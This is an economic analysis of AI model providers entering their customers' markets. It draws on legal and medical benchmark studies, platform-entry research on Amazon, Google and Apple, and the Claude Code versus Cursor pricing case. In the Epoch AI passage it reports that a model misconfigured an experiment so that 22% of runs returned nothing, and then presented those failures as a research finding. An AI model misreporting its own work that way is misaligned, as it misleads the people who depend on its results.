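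A general model also outperformed a specialised one in medicine. Nori and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, developed Medprompt, a method for using GPT-4 without specialised medical training. For each exam question, their software finds similar questions that the model has already answered and includes them as examples, along with the model's reasoning. It then runs the new question several times with the answer options in a different order and takes the most common answer. With this method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, against 86.5% for Google's specially trained Med-PaLM 2. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites the work as evidence that prompting alone can match or exceed specialised medical training. But Medprompt is itself a simple harness, so the study also showed that software around a model can improve its results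 a good deal.

Sam Altman gave start-ups a related warning on the podcast *20VC* in April 2024. He said they could assume that models would stay as they were and build products to fill the gaps, or assume that models would keep improving quickly. He warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" the companies that filled the gaps, just by doing its normal work. For example, a tool that corrects a model's arithmetic loses its purpose once the next model can do arithmetic, while an AI tutor gets better as the model improves.

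Altman had an interest in encouraging companies to count on OpenAI's progress, but better general models can make specialised products unnecessary, even if the model company promises to stay out of the market.

### Legal research

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, published its first legal study in February 2025. The study compared specialist products, including Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, with human lawyers on tasks set by law firms (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). The published results included no general assistant, and adding one became the most common request Vals received.

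Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published that October, compared ChatGPT with three specialist products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on American law with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing which system produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

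ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored six points higher on sources, which added only 2.4 points to their total score. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%.

Vals attributes the specialised products' lead on sources to their own databases, though these contain mainly public material. ChatGPT did better on sources when a question depended on very recent information, because it searched the open web. When it couldn't find a court judgment, it often answered from its training data and earned partial marks, but a lawyer preparing for court might prefer no answer.

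The test involved almost no workflow, since Vals sent each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up and none of the products' features for multi-step work. Vals also let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) noted that the market leaders were missing. The three companies whose products ChatGPT matched were therefore smaller ones that were willing to publish their scores. Vals discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

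Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. Alexander (2026), writing for the company in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, argues that the choice of tasks determines what a good score means. That is true, and it is a reason for caution when a vendor chooses the tasks used to test its own product.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at NYU Langone, an academic medical centre, found that general models beat it. Their study was first published as a preprint, and a revised version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert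 Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The table compares the parts of the two studies that used doctors' real questions.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialist products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
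| Where the questions came from | an organisation's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence's users |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Grading | each answer on its own | two answers side by side |
| Rated higher | the general models | OpenEvidence |

The NYU team also used standard benchmarks. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. A panel of AI models did the grading. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected to "fundamental flaws" in the first version. Reviewers also worried that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in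 training, so the team added the 100 real questions.

Feng and colleagues report each system's "win difference", the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, this was +25 points for OpenEvidence, about −2 for both Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter than the alternative, and graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so brevity may explain part of its poor result. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's. Even so, graders preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy in only 38% of its direct comparisons with Claude, and the rest were ties or wins for Claude.

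Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for it. Of the 12,000 physicians it invited, 1.2% completed the evaluation. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence accuses the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says it refused the team's request for access to its API to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU research, stands by the results and says the team made the disclosures that its institution and the journal require.

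In each study, the questions came from the same kind of system as the winner. Doctors may well ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things, but that can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led when physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The grading method and product versions may matter as much.

Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but a general model for difficult cases. If other doctors do the same, general models replace only some uses of the specialist product.

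### Models that application firms train themselves

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has gone further than most application firms in replacing its AI model suppliers. Its AI agent, Fin, handles more than two million conversations a week. In March 2026 it launched Apex 1.0, a model trained specifically for customer service. In Intercom's own tests, which it shared with VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69.6%.

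An improvement of two percentage points across two million conversations a week affects 40,000 of them. If each of these would otherwise take $5 of an employee's time, the improvement is worth about $10 million a year to Intercom's customers. For a product with 1,000 conversations a week, the same improvement would save only $100 a week, which couldn't pay for a research team. Intercom's team has 50 people. Foundation Capital makes the same point about scale and adds that a customer may prefer a faster and cheaper answer once a model is good enough.

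One large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it moved to Apex, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. But Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0, a general model that was almost a year old, so a newer general model might have produced some of that gain. Apex soon handled nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails, and Anthropic lost that work even though it had not entered the customer service market.

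Tunguz (2026) thinks such advantages "may be temporary", since general models keep improving. Intercom has responded by training again. Its Apex 2.0 starts from a stronger base model and uses more training data, and Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with version 1.0. Another model, for requests with several steps, achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5. These are again the company's own figures.

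The training data comes from past Fin conversations, with personal details removed and some customers excluded. A better general model will write better replies, but it won't have data on which replies solved the problems of a particular firm's customers. Specialised training can therefore stay useful for longer when it uses private data.

### Whole jobs instead of single questions

Legal and medical questions with short answers are a favourable test for a general assistant. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to a real job, using tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The models have to find the relevant context and use tools. Epoch grades the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model. (OpenAI has paid Epoch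 to build a mathematics benchmark.)

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that these newer models averaged 82% and 65% respectively. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

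Some of the failures were hard to see from the finished work. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. In November, models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check itself isn't a reliable way to catch such failures.

A customer who buys only a model has to find and fix these mistakes. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If a model drafts it and the employee can check and correct the draft in four, the customer saves six hours. The saving disappears if the employee has to repeat the analysis to discover that the token limit was wrong. A product built around the model could stop the experiment when too many runs come back empty. This check is ordinary software and easy to write for someone who knows that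 the problem occurs.

Application firms can also help customers choose a model. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its office-work tasks. A law firm can't tell from published scores which would do its own work better, so it is useful for an application firm to test both on realistic legal tasks.

Other tests of complete jobs show a similar gap, though it is closing. The best AI agent at first produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the testers had also improved the harness. Surge AI, which sells training data to model developers, gave agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5,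 met the passing standard of 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of its attempts.

These numbers may not apply to an ordinary tax office or bank. Epoch AI notes that AI was used to make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, a test based on the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. It says it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of that work.

General models do become good enough to handle some individual tasks without a specialised product. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. An application firm whose whole product was basic charts would struggle, but one that prepared complete research reports would have lower costs.

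### Why a test score doesn't choose the builder

A win for a specialist product shows that adapting a model to a field was worthwhile, but not that an independent company had to do it. Feng and colleagues read their result as evidence for the value of targeted engineering, which OpenAI could pay for as easily as OpenEvidence could. Google already trains its own family of medical models, MedGemma. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions and found that the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

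Even when a general model outperforms specialised products, customers may not be able to use it for the job. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* describes a blinded comparison in which doctors at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. But Prof. Valmed is a certified medical device under EU rules, which allows doctors to use it directly in clinical decisions and with patients' data. A hospital might choose the lower-rated product for that reason alone. OpenAI could seek certification for its own medical product, but it would then have to accept the obligations that come with certification.

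A provider deciding whether to build a specialised product should compare the value it would add over existing products with the value it could add elsewhere. Even a fair test of two finished products doesn't make this comparison. Suppose a hospital would get 75 units of value from a clinical tool made by one of the provider's customers, and 80 from a new tool made by the provider. The new tool adds 5 units for that hospital, which the provider has to weigh against the cost of building it and the value the same engineers could have added in a field with no good product. If they could have added 30 units there, the provider should leave the clinical tool to its customer, even though its own would be better. If the existing tool were worth only 20, the new one would add 60, and the provider should probably build it.

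## What happened when earlier platform companies entered or stayed out

Other suppliers have had to choose between serving their customers and competing with them, so there is some evidence on whether entry drives builders away. The histories of TSMC, Arm and Salesforce show how a supplier's decision not to compete with its customers can last or end. Researchers have also compared markets that a platform owner entered with similar markets it did not enter, to estimate the effect of entry itself on what other firms do.

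### Three suppliers that held back

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has made chips for other companies since 1987 and promises not to design or sell any of its own. Before that, a chip designer without a factory usually had to rent spare capacity from a company that also sold chips. The owner could put its own products first when capacity ran short, or learn from the designs. TSMC's promise removed that worry, and the company now has more than 500 customers and takes around 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking. Samsung, by contrast, made the iPhone's processors while selling phones that competed with it, and in 2014 Apple began moving that work to TSMC.

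TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers is easy to check, because a TSMC-branded chip would be hard to hide. However, TSMC owns about a third of Global Unichip, which designs chips to customers' orders. The promise also doesn't fully explain TSMC's success. Its factories have often been the best available, which let it charge enough to earn high profits without selling its own chips. An AI provider could make the same promise, but its profits would depend on keeping a similar lead in models.

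Arm stayed out of its customers' business for longer than most suppliers, but later entered it. From 1990 it designed processors and licensed the designs to other companies, which paid a fee and a royalty on each chip. By July 2026 it was preparing to ship its first self-designed data-centre processor, the Arm AGI CPU, before the end of the year. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reports that Arm expects to list chip sales as a separate source of revenue in the financial year starting in April 2027. LeMagIT's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the chip as coming at the expense of the chip designers that license Arm's technology.

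Arm still serves those designers. In September it announced the Neoverse CSS N4, a new design for data-centre chips, alongside its own processor, the AGI CPU (Patrizio, 2026, *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*). In October it was promoting server racks based on the AGI CPU, including systems from partners (Arm, 2026). It is too early to know whether licensees will leave, and they can't leave quickly because they have years of software and engineering tied to Arm's designs. In 2025 Qualcomm, one of the largest licensees, bought a company that designs processors on RISC-V, a free alternative, but it had already been fighting Arm in court over licence terms since 2022.

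Veeva, which a former Salesforce executive co-founded in 2007, built software for drug companies' sales representatives on Salesforce's platform. Under their contract, Salesforce agreed not to sell a competing product aimed at those companies, and Veeva committed to buying a minimum amount from Salesforce. In December 2022 Veeva announced that it would let the contract expire in September 2025 and move its customers to its own platform, Vault. Salesforce responded with its own life-sciences product, partly using software licensed from Veeva's rival IQVIA. Some large drug companies, such as Novartis, have since chosen Salesforce, while others, such as GSK, have chosen Veeva.

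For more than a decade, the contract kept the two companies from competing, and Veeva's annual revenue grew past $2 billion. Salesforce honored the contract but still ended up with a rival, because Veeva had become large enough to build its own platform. An AI provider runs the same risk with any application firm that learns to train its own models, as Intercom has.

### Amazon and its sellers

The effect of a platform owner entering a market is hard to measure because owners choose which markets to enter. If Amazon begins selling a toy and the toy then sells well, Amazon may have picked a toy that was already becoming popular.

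In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) tracked 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It favoured products with strong demand, higher prices and good reviews. It tended to avoid products that required sellers to answer many customer questions, which suggests that it preferred markets where it needed little product knowledge.

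To allow for this pattern, Zhu and Liu used each product's price, sales rank, ratings and other features to estimate how likely Amazon was to enter. They then paired each product Amazon had entered with one it had been about as likely to enter but had not. For example, they would compare a popular, well-reviewed $40 toy with a similar toy rather than an obscure garden tool.

The products Amazon began selling itself sold better than matched products it did not sell. Prices were about the same in both groups, but shipping cost buyers $1.84 less on average for the products Amazon entered. The original sellers of those products were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them, although more than 40% of sellers in both groups had done so.

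Zhu and Liu also compared 954 sellers that had faced Amazon's entry with 1,527 that had not. They looked at how each seller's product range changed between the two dates, so that permanent differences in size would not affect the result. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered by 24.1% relative to the others. They also became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses.

This is the best evidence that entry discourages complementors, but matching accounts only for features the researchers could observe. They calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of Amazon's entry by at least 30% to explain away their matched results. Because they had data from only two dates, they also couldn't check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking before Amazon entered.

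### Android developers who saw Google coming

Fear of hold-up should affect firms both before and after a platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu tested this with Android apps in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (2019). They found 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple began competing with developers on the iPhone. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of these cases, and Apple had entered first in 80% of those. Android developers could therefore treat an Apple launch as a sign that Google might enter next.

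Wen and Zhu studied three such warnings, for flashlight apps, podcast apps and apps that lock a phone to a single task. They compared the threatened apps with unthreatened apps in the same category. Apple's launches set the timing of the warnings, so Google's tendency to enter popular Android markets couldn't directly produce the result. But a sudden rise in demand for podcasts on both iPhones and Android phones could still affect the result if it influenced Apple's decision.

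Wen and Zhu, who measured innovation mainly through updates, found that developers on average reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. The developers also updated their other apps 4% more and released 3% to 10% more new apps. Developers of popular threatened apps instead increased innovation on those apps by 7.8%. Their large user bases gave them a better chance of competing with Google or persuading it to buy them.

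Users may have lost little when developers moved on from flashlight apps, since many of the apps did the same thing. The small average effect is also a poor guide to products that take years to build, because a developer can write a flashlight app quickly and start a different one if Google copies it.

### Google Photos and Instagram

On 28 May 2015 Google released Photos, a free app for storing, editing and sharing pictures, without announcing it in advance. It had 100 million monthly users within five months. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) tracks 1,266 other photography apps and 5,700 entertainment apps from three months before the release to three months after.

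Photography and entertainment apps had been releasing major updates at similar rates. After Photos appeared, the monthly probability of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points more for photography apps than for entertainment apps. This was a very large difference, since major updates occurred in fewer than 2% of the monthly observations. Because the comparison measures changes, photography's popularity before the release can't explain the difference alone, but something else that happened to photography apps that summer could.

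Developers might have been racing to keep up with Google, or Photos might have drawn attention to photography apps in general. The evidence favours the second explanation. Other photography apps received more reviews, and their ratings did not fall, as they might have if Google had made them look worse. When Foerderer and colleagues accounted for the extra reviews, the estimated effect of Google's entry fell by about a third. Reviews are an imperfect measure of attention, though, because an update can itself prompt users to write one. The 2018 journal version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* adds that the extra attention mattered most for larger developers and those with more varied products.

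Facebook entered photo sharing by buying Instagram for $1 billion in 2012. In *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, Li and Agarwal (2017) examined what happened when Facebook then connected the app more closely to its own site. They estimated how much extra value users got from Instagram after the connection, to avoid counting the app's existing popularity as an effect of Facebook's decision. People used Instagram much more to share photos on Facebook, and demand for photo-sharing apps rose overall. Small rivals lost users, but large ones did not.

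The result is mixed for companies that build on a platform, and it comes from an acquisition that made Instagram's founders rich. A start-up might reasonably see that payout as a reason to build a photo app. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when a platform owner builds its own version and pays the existing companies nothing.

### Twenty-two entries by Apple

*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) looks at 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market on the iPhone, such as translation, sleep tracking or measuring with the camera. Comparing several entries can show how much the effect varies, which studies of a single entry can't. The name comes from Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an outside app called Watson.

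Leyden used a language model to find apps with descriptions similar to that of Apple's product. He then compared iPhone apps with Android apps in the same market, before and after Apple entered. A general rise in interest in sleep tracking should have affected both groups. The comparison would be misleading only if iPhone apps in that market were already following a different trend from Android apps.

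After Apple entered, about 22% fewer new apps appeared than would otherwise have been expected, while apps left the market at nearly the same rate. Existing apps became 5.8 percentage points less likely to be free. Leyden suggests that Apple's free product attracted the users who cared most about price, leaving other developers with customers more willing to pay.

The 22% figure should be treated with caution, because Leyden's January 2026 draft found a fall of only 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since the January estimate's margin of error ran from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 27%. The January draft also counted only apps that had spent at least 10% of their days in a top-200 list, which left out many short-lived newcomers. The July version counts any app that reached such a list for a day, and its margin of error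 runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 33%. Leyden also changed the list of entries and some of their dates between the drafts.

The effects varied a good deal from market to market. The number of apps leaving rose significantly in 27% of markets and fell significantly in 32%. In 86% of markets, Leyden found no clear change in how often existing apps released updates. Other developers' prices rose about 12 times as much when Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system as when it released a separate app.

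Findings differ even among studies of the same app stores. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, while Google's took users from them. Later work by Jamison and Yu, cited by Leyden, covered many markets in both stores and found that entry increased downloads of outside apps overall.

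### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Foerderer and colleagues measured updates to existing apps, while Leyden's 22% figure is for new apps. A platform's entry could easily increase one and reduce the other. The platforms and firms also differed in ways that affect how much a firm building on a platform has to fear from its entry.

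| Study | Did the category get more attention? | Who did better than average? | Where could affected firms turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Liu | yes, but Amazon sold the same item | not clear | other products or other online shops |
| Wen and Zhu | not from Google, which had not yet entered | developers of popular apps | other kinds of app |
| Foerderer and colleagues | yes, according to reviews | larger and more diversified developers | other kinds of app |
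| Li and Agarwal | yes | large rival apps | other social networks |
| Leyden | probably, since apps gained ratings faster | apps less similar to Apple's | other kinds of app or Android |

Attention helps a complementor only if its product differs from the platform owner's. Someone who tries Google Photos may decide they also want a better editing app, but someone who buys a toy from Amazon has no reason to buy the same toy from another seller. Leyden's results fit this explanation, because the apps that gained ratings differed from Apple's product, while the closest competitors to Apple's product gained nothing and may have lost.

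Larger developers can benefit more from the attention that a platform company's entry attracts. Suppose that Google's entry brings 5% more people to photography apps. An app with a million users could gain 50,000, and the added revenue might pay for another programmer, while an app with 1,000 users would gain 50. Larger developers can also survive a bad year. Similarly, an AI model company's entry into law might help Harvey but close a five-person start-up.

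Firms that can sell elsewhere may invest less in a platform without investing less overall. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi's *Competing with the platform* (2024) studied Apple's 2017 release of a file-management app. Developers who sold only through Apple worked harder on their competing apps, while those who also sold on Android shifted effort there. The second group would have looked discouraged to Apple, even though Android users were getting better apps.

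A business that sells through a platform also loses more when the platform's owner copies its successful product than when the owner enters a market that nobody had served well. Amazon targeted products that were already selling well. Apple has tended to enter categories with dissatisfied users and little innovation, according to research that Leyden cites.

### Bans and imitation

Some politicians have proposed banning platform owners from selling on their own marketplaces. Hagiu, Teh and Wright found in *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* (2022) that a ban would often help outside sellers but hurt consumers, because the platform's own product limits what other sellers can charge.

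In an invented example, a buyer values an innovative seller's product at 30, the platform's at 24 and those of ordinary sellers at 20. Each product costs 10 to make. The ordinary sellers compete until their price is 10, so buying from one of them would leave the buyer 10 better off. The innovative seller can therefore charge up to 20 and still win the sale. If the platform offers its own product at 10, the buyer would be 14 better off buying that, so the innovative seller has to cut its price to 16. Banning the platform from selling its own product would raise the price back to 20.

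But if the platform copies the innovative product exactly, the price falls to 10 and the seller can't recover the cost of inventing it. Buyers benefit from the lower price now but may miss out on future inventions. Hagiu and colleagues therefore prefer rules against copying innovative products and against steering buyers towards the platform's own goods. Such rules would keep the price competition and remove much of the harm, but they would be harder to enforce than a ban because a regulator would have to decide what counts as a copy.

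Platform owners can make copying more profitable by using sales data to see which products succeed. Madsen and Vellodi (2025), in *Insider Imitation*, found that forbidding the use of this data could either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how risky new products are. Suppose copying a product costs 20 and earns 100 if the product is a success:

- If only one new product in ten succeeds, copying without data earns 10 on average, so the platform doesn't do it. With data, it can wait and copy only the successes. Taking away the data protects the inventors.
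- If six in ten succeed, copying without data earns 60 on average, so the platform copies everything straight away. With data, it might wait to see which products succeed, which gives inventors some time without competition. Taking away the data could leave them worse off.

An AI provider's customers range between these two cases. A start-up trying to automate a task that no software has handled before is close to the first, so it would gain the most from a rule that bars the provider from using its data. A firm that adds a chat window to an ordinary database is closer to the second, because the provider could guess that the idea will work without seeing the firm's data.

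### What carries over to AI

In the earlier example of 100 niches, the provider would still earn more by entering if the number of new products fell by 22%. It earned 600 by staying out of all the niches. If it entered them all and 78 firms still built products, it would earn 78 × 14 = 1,092. The number of products would have to fall by about 57% before staying out earned more. So a provider may profit from entry even if it discourages builders.

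But developers already knew in 2016 that Apple might copy their apps, so the 22% leaves out anyone already deterred by that general fear. The figure also counts all apps equally, though losing 22 simple tools out of 100 would matter less than losing the two or three best products.

Application firms can switch models, as Replit did, much more easily than app developers can leave Android, where the users are. A model provider therefore risks losing more than Google did. Google keeps the phone's owner as a user when a developer stops updating an Android app, but Anthropic would immediately lose revenue if Harvey moved its work to another model. The number of legal products might not fall, so counting products alone would not reveal that loss.

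Easy switching between models also makes application firms less vulnerable. They reach customers through their own sales staff, and a model provider can't push them down a list of search results as Amazon can with a seller. The discouraging effect should therefore be weaker than on Amazon, at least for firms that have their own customers and can get an equally good model elsewhere.

On the other hand, a new model can take over more of a specialised product by doing some of its work itself. Google's flashlight app used the same lamp as everyone else's and didn't make it brighter. The nearest equivalent in Leyden's study is a feature that Apple built into the phone, which affected pricing much more than a separate app did.

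Such features sometimes helped other developers too. In 2017 Apple released ARKit, which let developers place virtual objects in a camera's view of the real world without writing the underlying software. A better model can likewise help an application firm if the provider sells it on fair terms. The firm then has to add something of its own, just as developers had to find uses for ARKit that Apple hadn't thought of.

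The extra attention that helped photography apps may not last in AI. Harvey already has thousands of customers, and few large law firms would first learn about legal AI from Anthropic. A provider's entry could create more demand in industries where most businesses haven't tried a specialised product. Those industries also have the fewest firms with much to lose from the provider's arrival.

Sellers on Amazon can replace one product with another fairly cheaply. Zhu and Liu think this partly explains why Amazon enters its sellers' markets more freely than Intel entered the markets of companies making complementary products. A company that resells a model with a short set of instructions can also switch products fairly cheaply, but Thomson Reuters, which spent thousands of hours of expert time preparing legal questions, cannot. Fear of entry should therefore discourage expensive products most,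 though no study has yet measured this effect among AI application firms.

Such a study would need a good comparison group. If Anthropic's entry into law also frightened start-ups in insurance, comparing the two industries would show little difference, even if both had lost products. Leyden could compare iPhone apps with Android apps because Apple doesn't sell competing apps to most Android users. AI has no equally separate group. An application firm that avoids Anthropic's models can still face competition from Anthropic's products, and OpenAI and Google are entering markets too.

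## Coding: Claude Code and Cursor

A model provider has competed with one of its own large customers for longer in programming than in any other industry. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when Cursor was among the biggest buyers of its models, and the two companies sold rival tools for eighteen months before SpaceX bought Cursor. The case provides revenues, prices and a sale to examine, though nobody can say how Cursor would have done without Claude Code.

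### The market before February 2025

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had made AI coding help familiar before Cursor came out. Cursor is made by Anysphere, a San Francisco company founded in 2022, and Brookings describes the tool as largely built on Anthropic's models. According to Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*, Claude was also the default model in two similar tools, Windsurf and Bolt.new, and API access brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue by March 2025.

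Cursor was still small at the end of 2024. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* puts its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $100 million. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the time, so Cursor could have supplied at most about a tenth of it, unless Cursor spent more on Claude than it collected from users.

The two products worked differently at first. Cursor is a code editor based on VS Code, Microsoft's free editor. Programmers see their files on screen, and the model suggests the next lines or makes changes on request. Claude Code ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. If a shop's checkout page crashed whenever the basket was empty, a programmer could describe the fault and leave Claude Code to find the right file, change it, run the tests and try again if they failed.

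Each company has since added many of the other's features, and Cursor now sells a terminal tool and agents that run in the cloud. But long unattended tasks use far more tokens than suggesting the next line of code, which became a problem for Cursor because it was paying for tokens by the million.

### Launch and growth

Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025 and the general version in May, which is why Futurum Group dates the launch to mid-2025. Futurum reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026.

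Cursor also grew very quickly. The table combines figures from Sacra, Futurum Group and Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for 60 billion*.

| Annualised revenue | Cursor | Claude Code | Anthropic as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $0.1 billion | – | $1 billion |
| March 2025 | $0.2 billion | preview only | – |
| End of 2025 | – | at least $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Early 2026 | over $2 billion | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion |
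| May 2026 | $4 billion (estimate) | – | $47 billion |

Techzine also gives a lower figure for Cursor, $2.6 billion, but that covers only sales to businesses. Claude Code's figure depends partly on how Anthropic divides its subscription revenue, since the same monthly fee covers both Claude Code and ordinary chat.

So Cursor's revenue grew about twentyfold in the fourteen months after March 2025, with its main supplier competing against it. Growth then seems to have slowed. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, cites a SpaceX filing that shows $608 million of revenue from Cursor between 14 August and the end of September. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, only 15% or so above Sacra's estimate for May. (The comparison is rough, because one figure is an outside estimate and the other is revenue in a company's accounts.)

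Estimates of market share differ because they measure different things. Brookings cites the research company CB Insights, which found in early 2026 that Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had roughly equal shares and together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, or about a quarter each. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%.

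CB Insights counted the tools that programmers use, while Menlo counted the models inside them. When a programmer uses Claude in Cursor, CB Insights counts it toward Cursor's share and Menlo counts it toward Anthropic's, so both estimates can be right. If Claude Code had 24% of the market, Anthropic would reach 54% by supplying the models for about 40% of the work in everyone else's tools. Both estimates predate OpenAI's gains in the second half of 2026.

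### The price problem

Cursor paid Anthropic for each token. Anthropic at first charged Claude Code users the same way, but in May 2025 it added the tool to its $100 and $200 monthly subscriptions. A heavy user could then get Claude from Anthropic for a fixed fee, while Cursor's bill for a similar user rose with every request.

An example with today's list prices and invented usage figures shows the size of the gap. Suppose a coding agent makes 60 calls to Claude Fable 5.2 to complete one task. On average, each call re-sends 80,000 tokens of earlier conversation and files, adds 3,000 new tokens, and gets 1,000 back.

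- The re-sent text comes to 4.8 million tokens. At Anthropic's reduced rate of 20 cents per million, it costs 96 cents.
- The new input comes to 180,000 tokens. At $8 per million, it costs $1.44.
- The output comes to 60,000 tokens. At $40 per million, it costs $2.40.

The task therefore costs $4.80. The next table compares Anthropic with an independent firm that buys access at these prices, assuming both charge $200 a month. Anthropic's prospectus implies that the company spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, so the table assumes that it spends 72 cents to provide $4.80 worth of usage.

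| Tasks in a month | Independent firm pays for access | Independent firm keeps | Anthropic pays to serve | Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $48 | $152 | $7 | $193 |
| 40 | $192 | $8 | $29 | $171 |
| 100 | $480 | −$280 | $72 | $128 |

The independent firm starts to lose money at 42 tasks a month and Anthropic at 278. The firm would need a 58% discount to break even on the heaviest user in the table. Cursor's discount isn't public, but even Replit's discount from OpenAI was only a little over 30%. Anthropic also limits how much its subscribers can use, but the SemiAnalysis tests described earlier suggest that the limits on its $200 plan are generous compared with OpenAI's.

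The last column leaves out what Anthropic might have earned by selling access instead. If the heavy user would otherwise have done the same 100 tasks in Cursor, Anthropic would have collected $480 from Cursor and kept $408 after serving costs, over three times what it keeps from the subscription. The cheap subscription makes sense if many such users would have gone to OpenAI or done far less with AI at $480 a month, or if Anthropic was willing to give up some profit to win programmers from Cursor. The prices look the same in each case, so they don't show which reason mattered most.

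Makers of independent tools can't easily avoid the problem by letting users bring their own Claude subscriptions. Some makers of AI agents relied on this until Anthropic stopped it for heavy users in April 2026.

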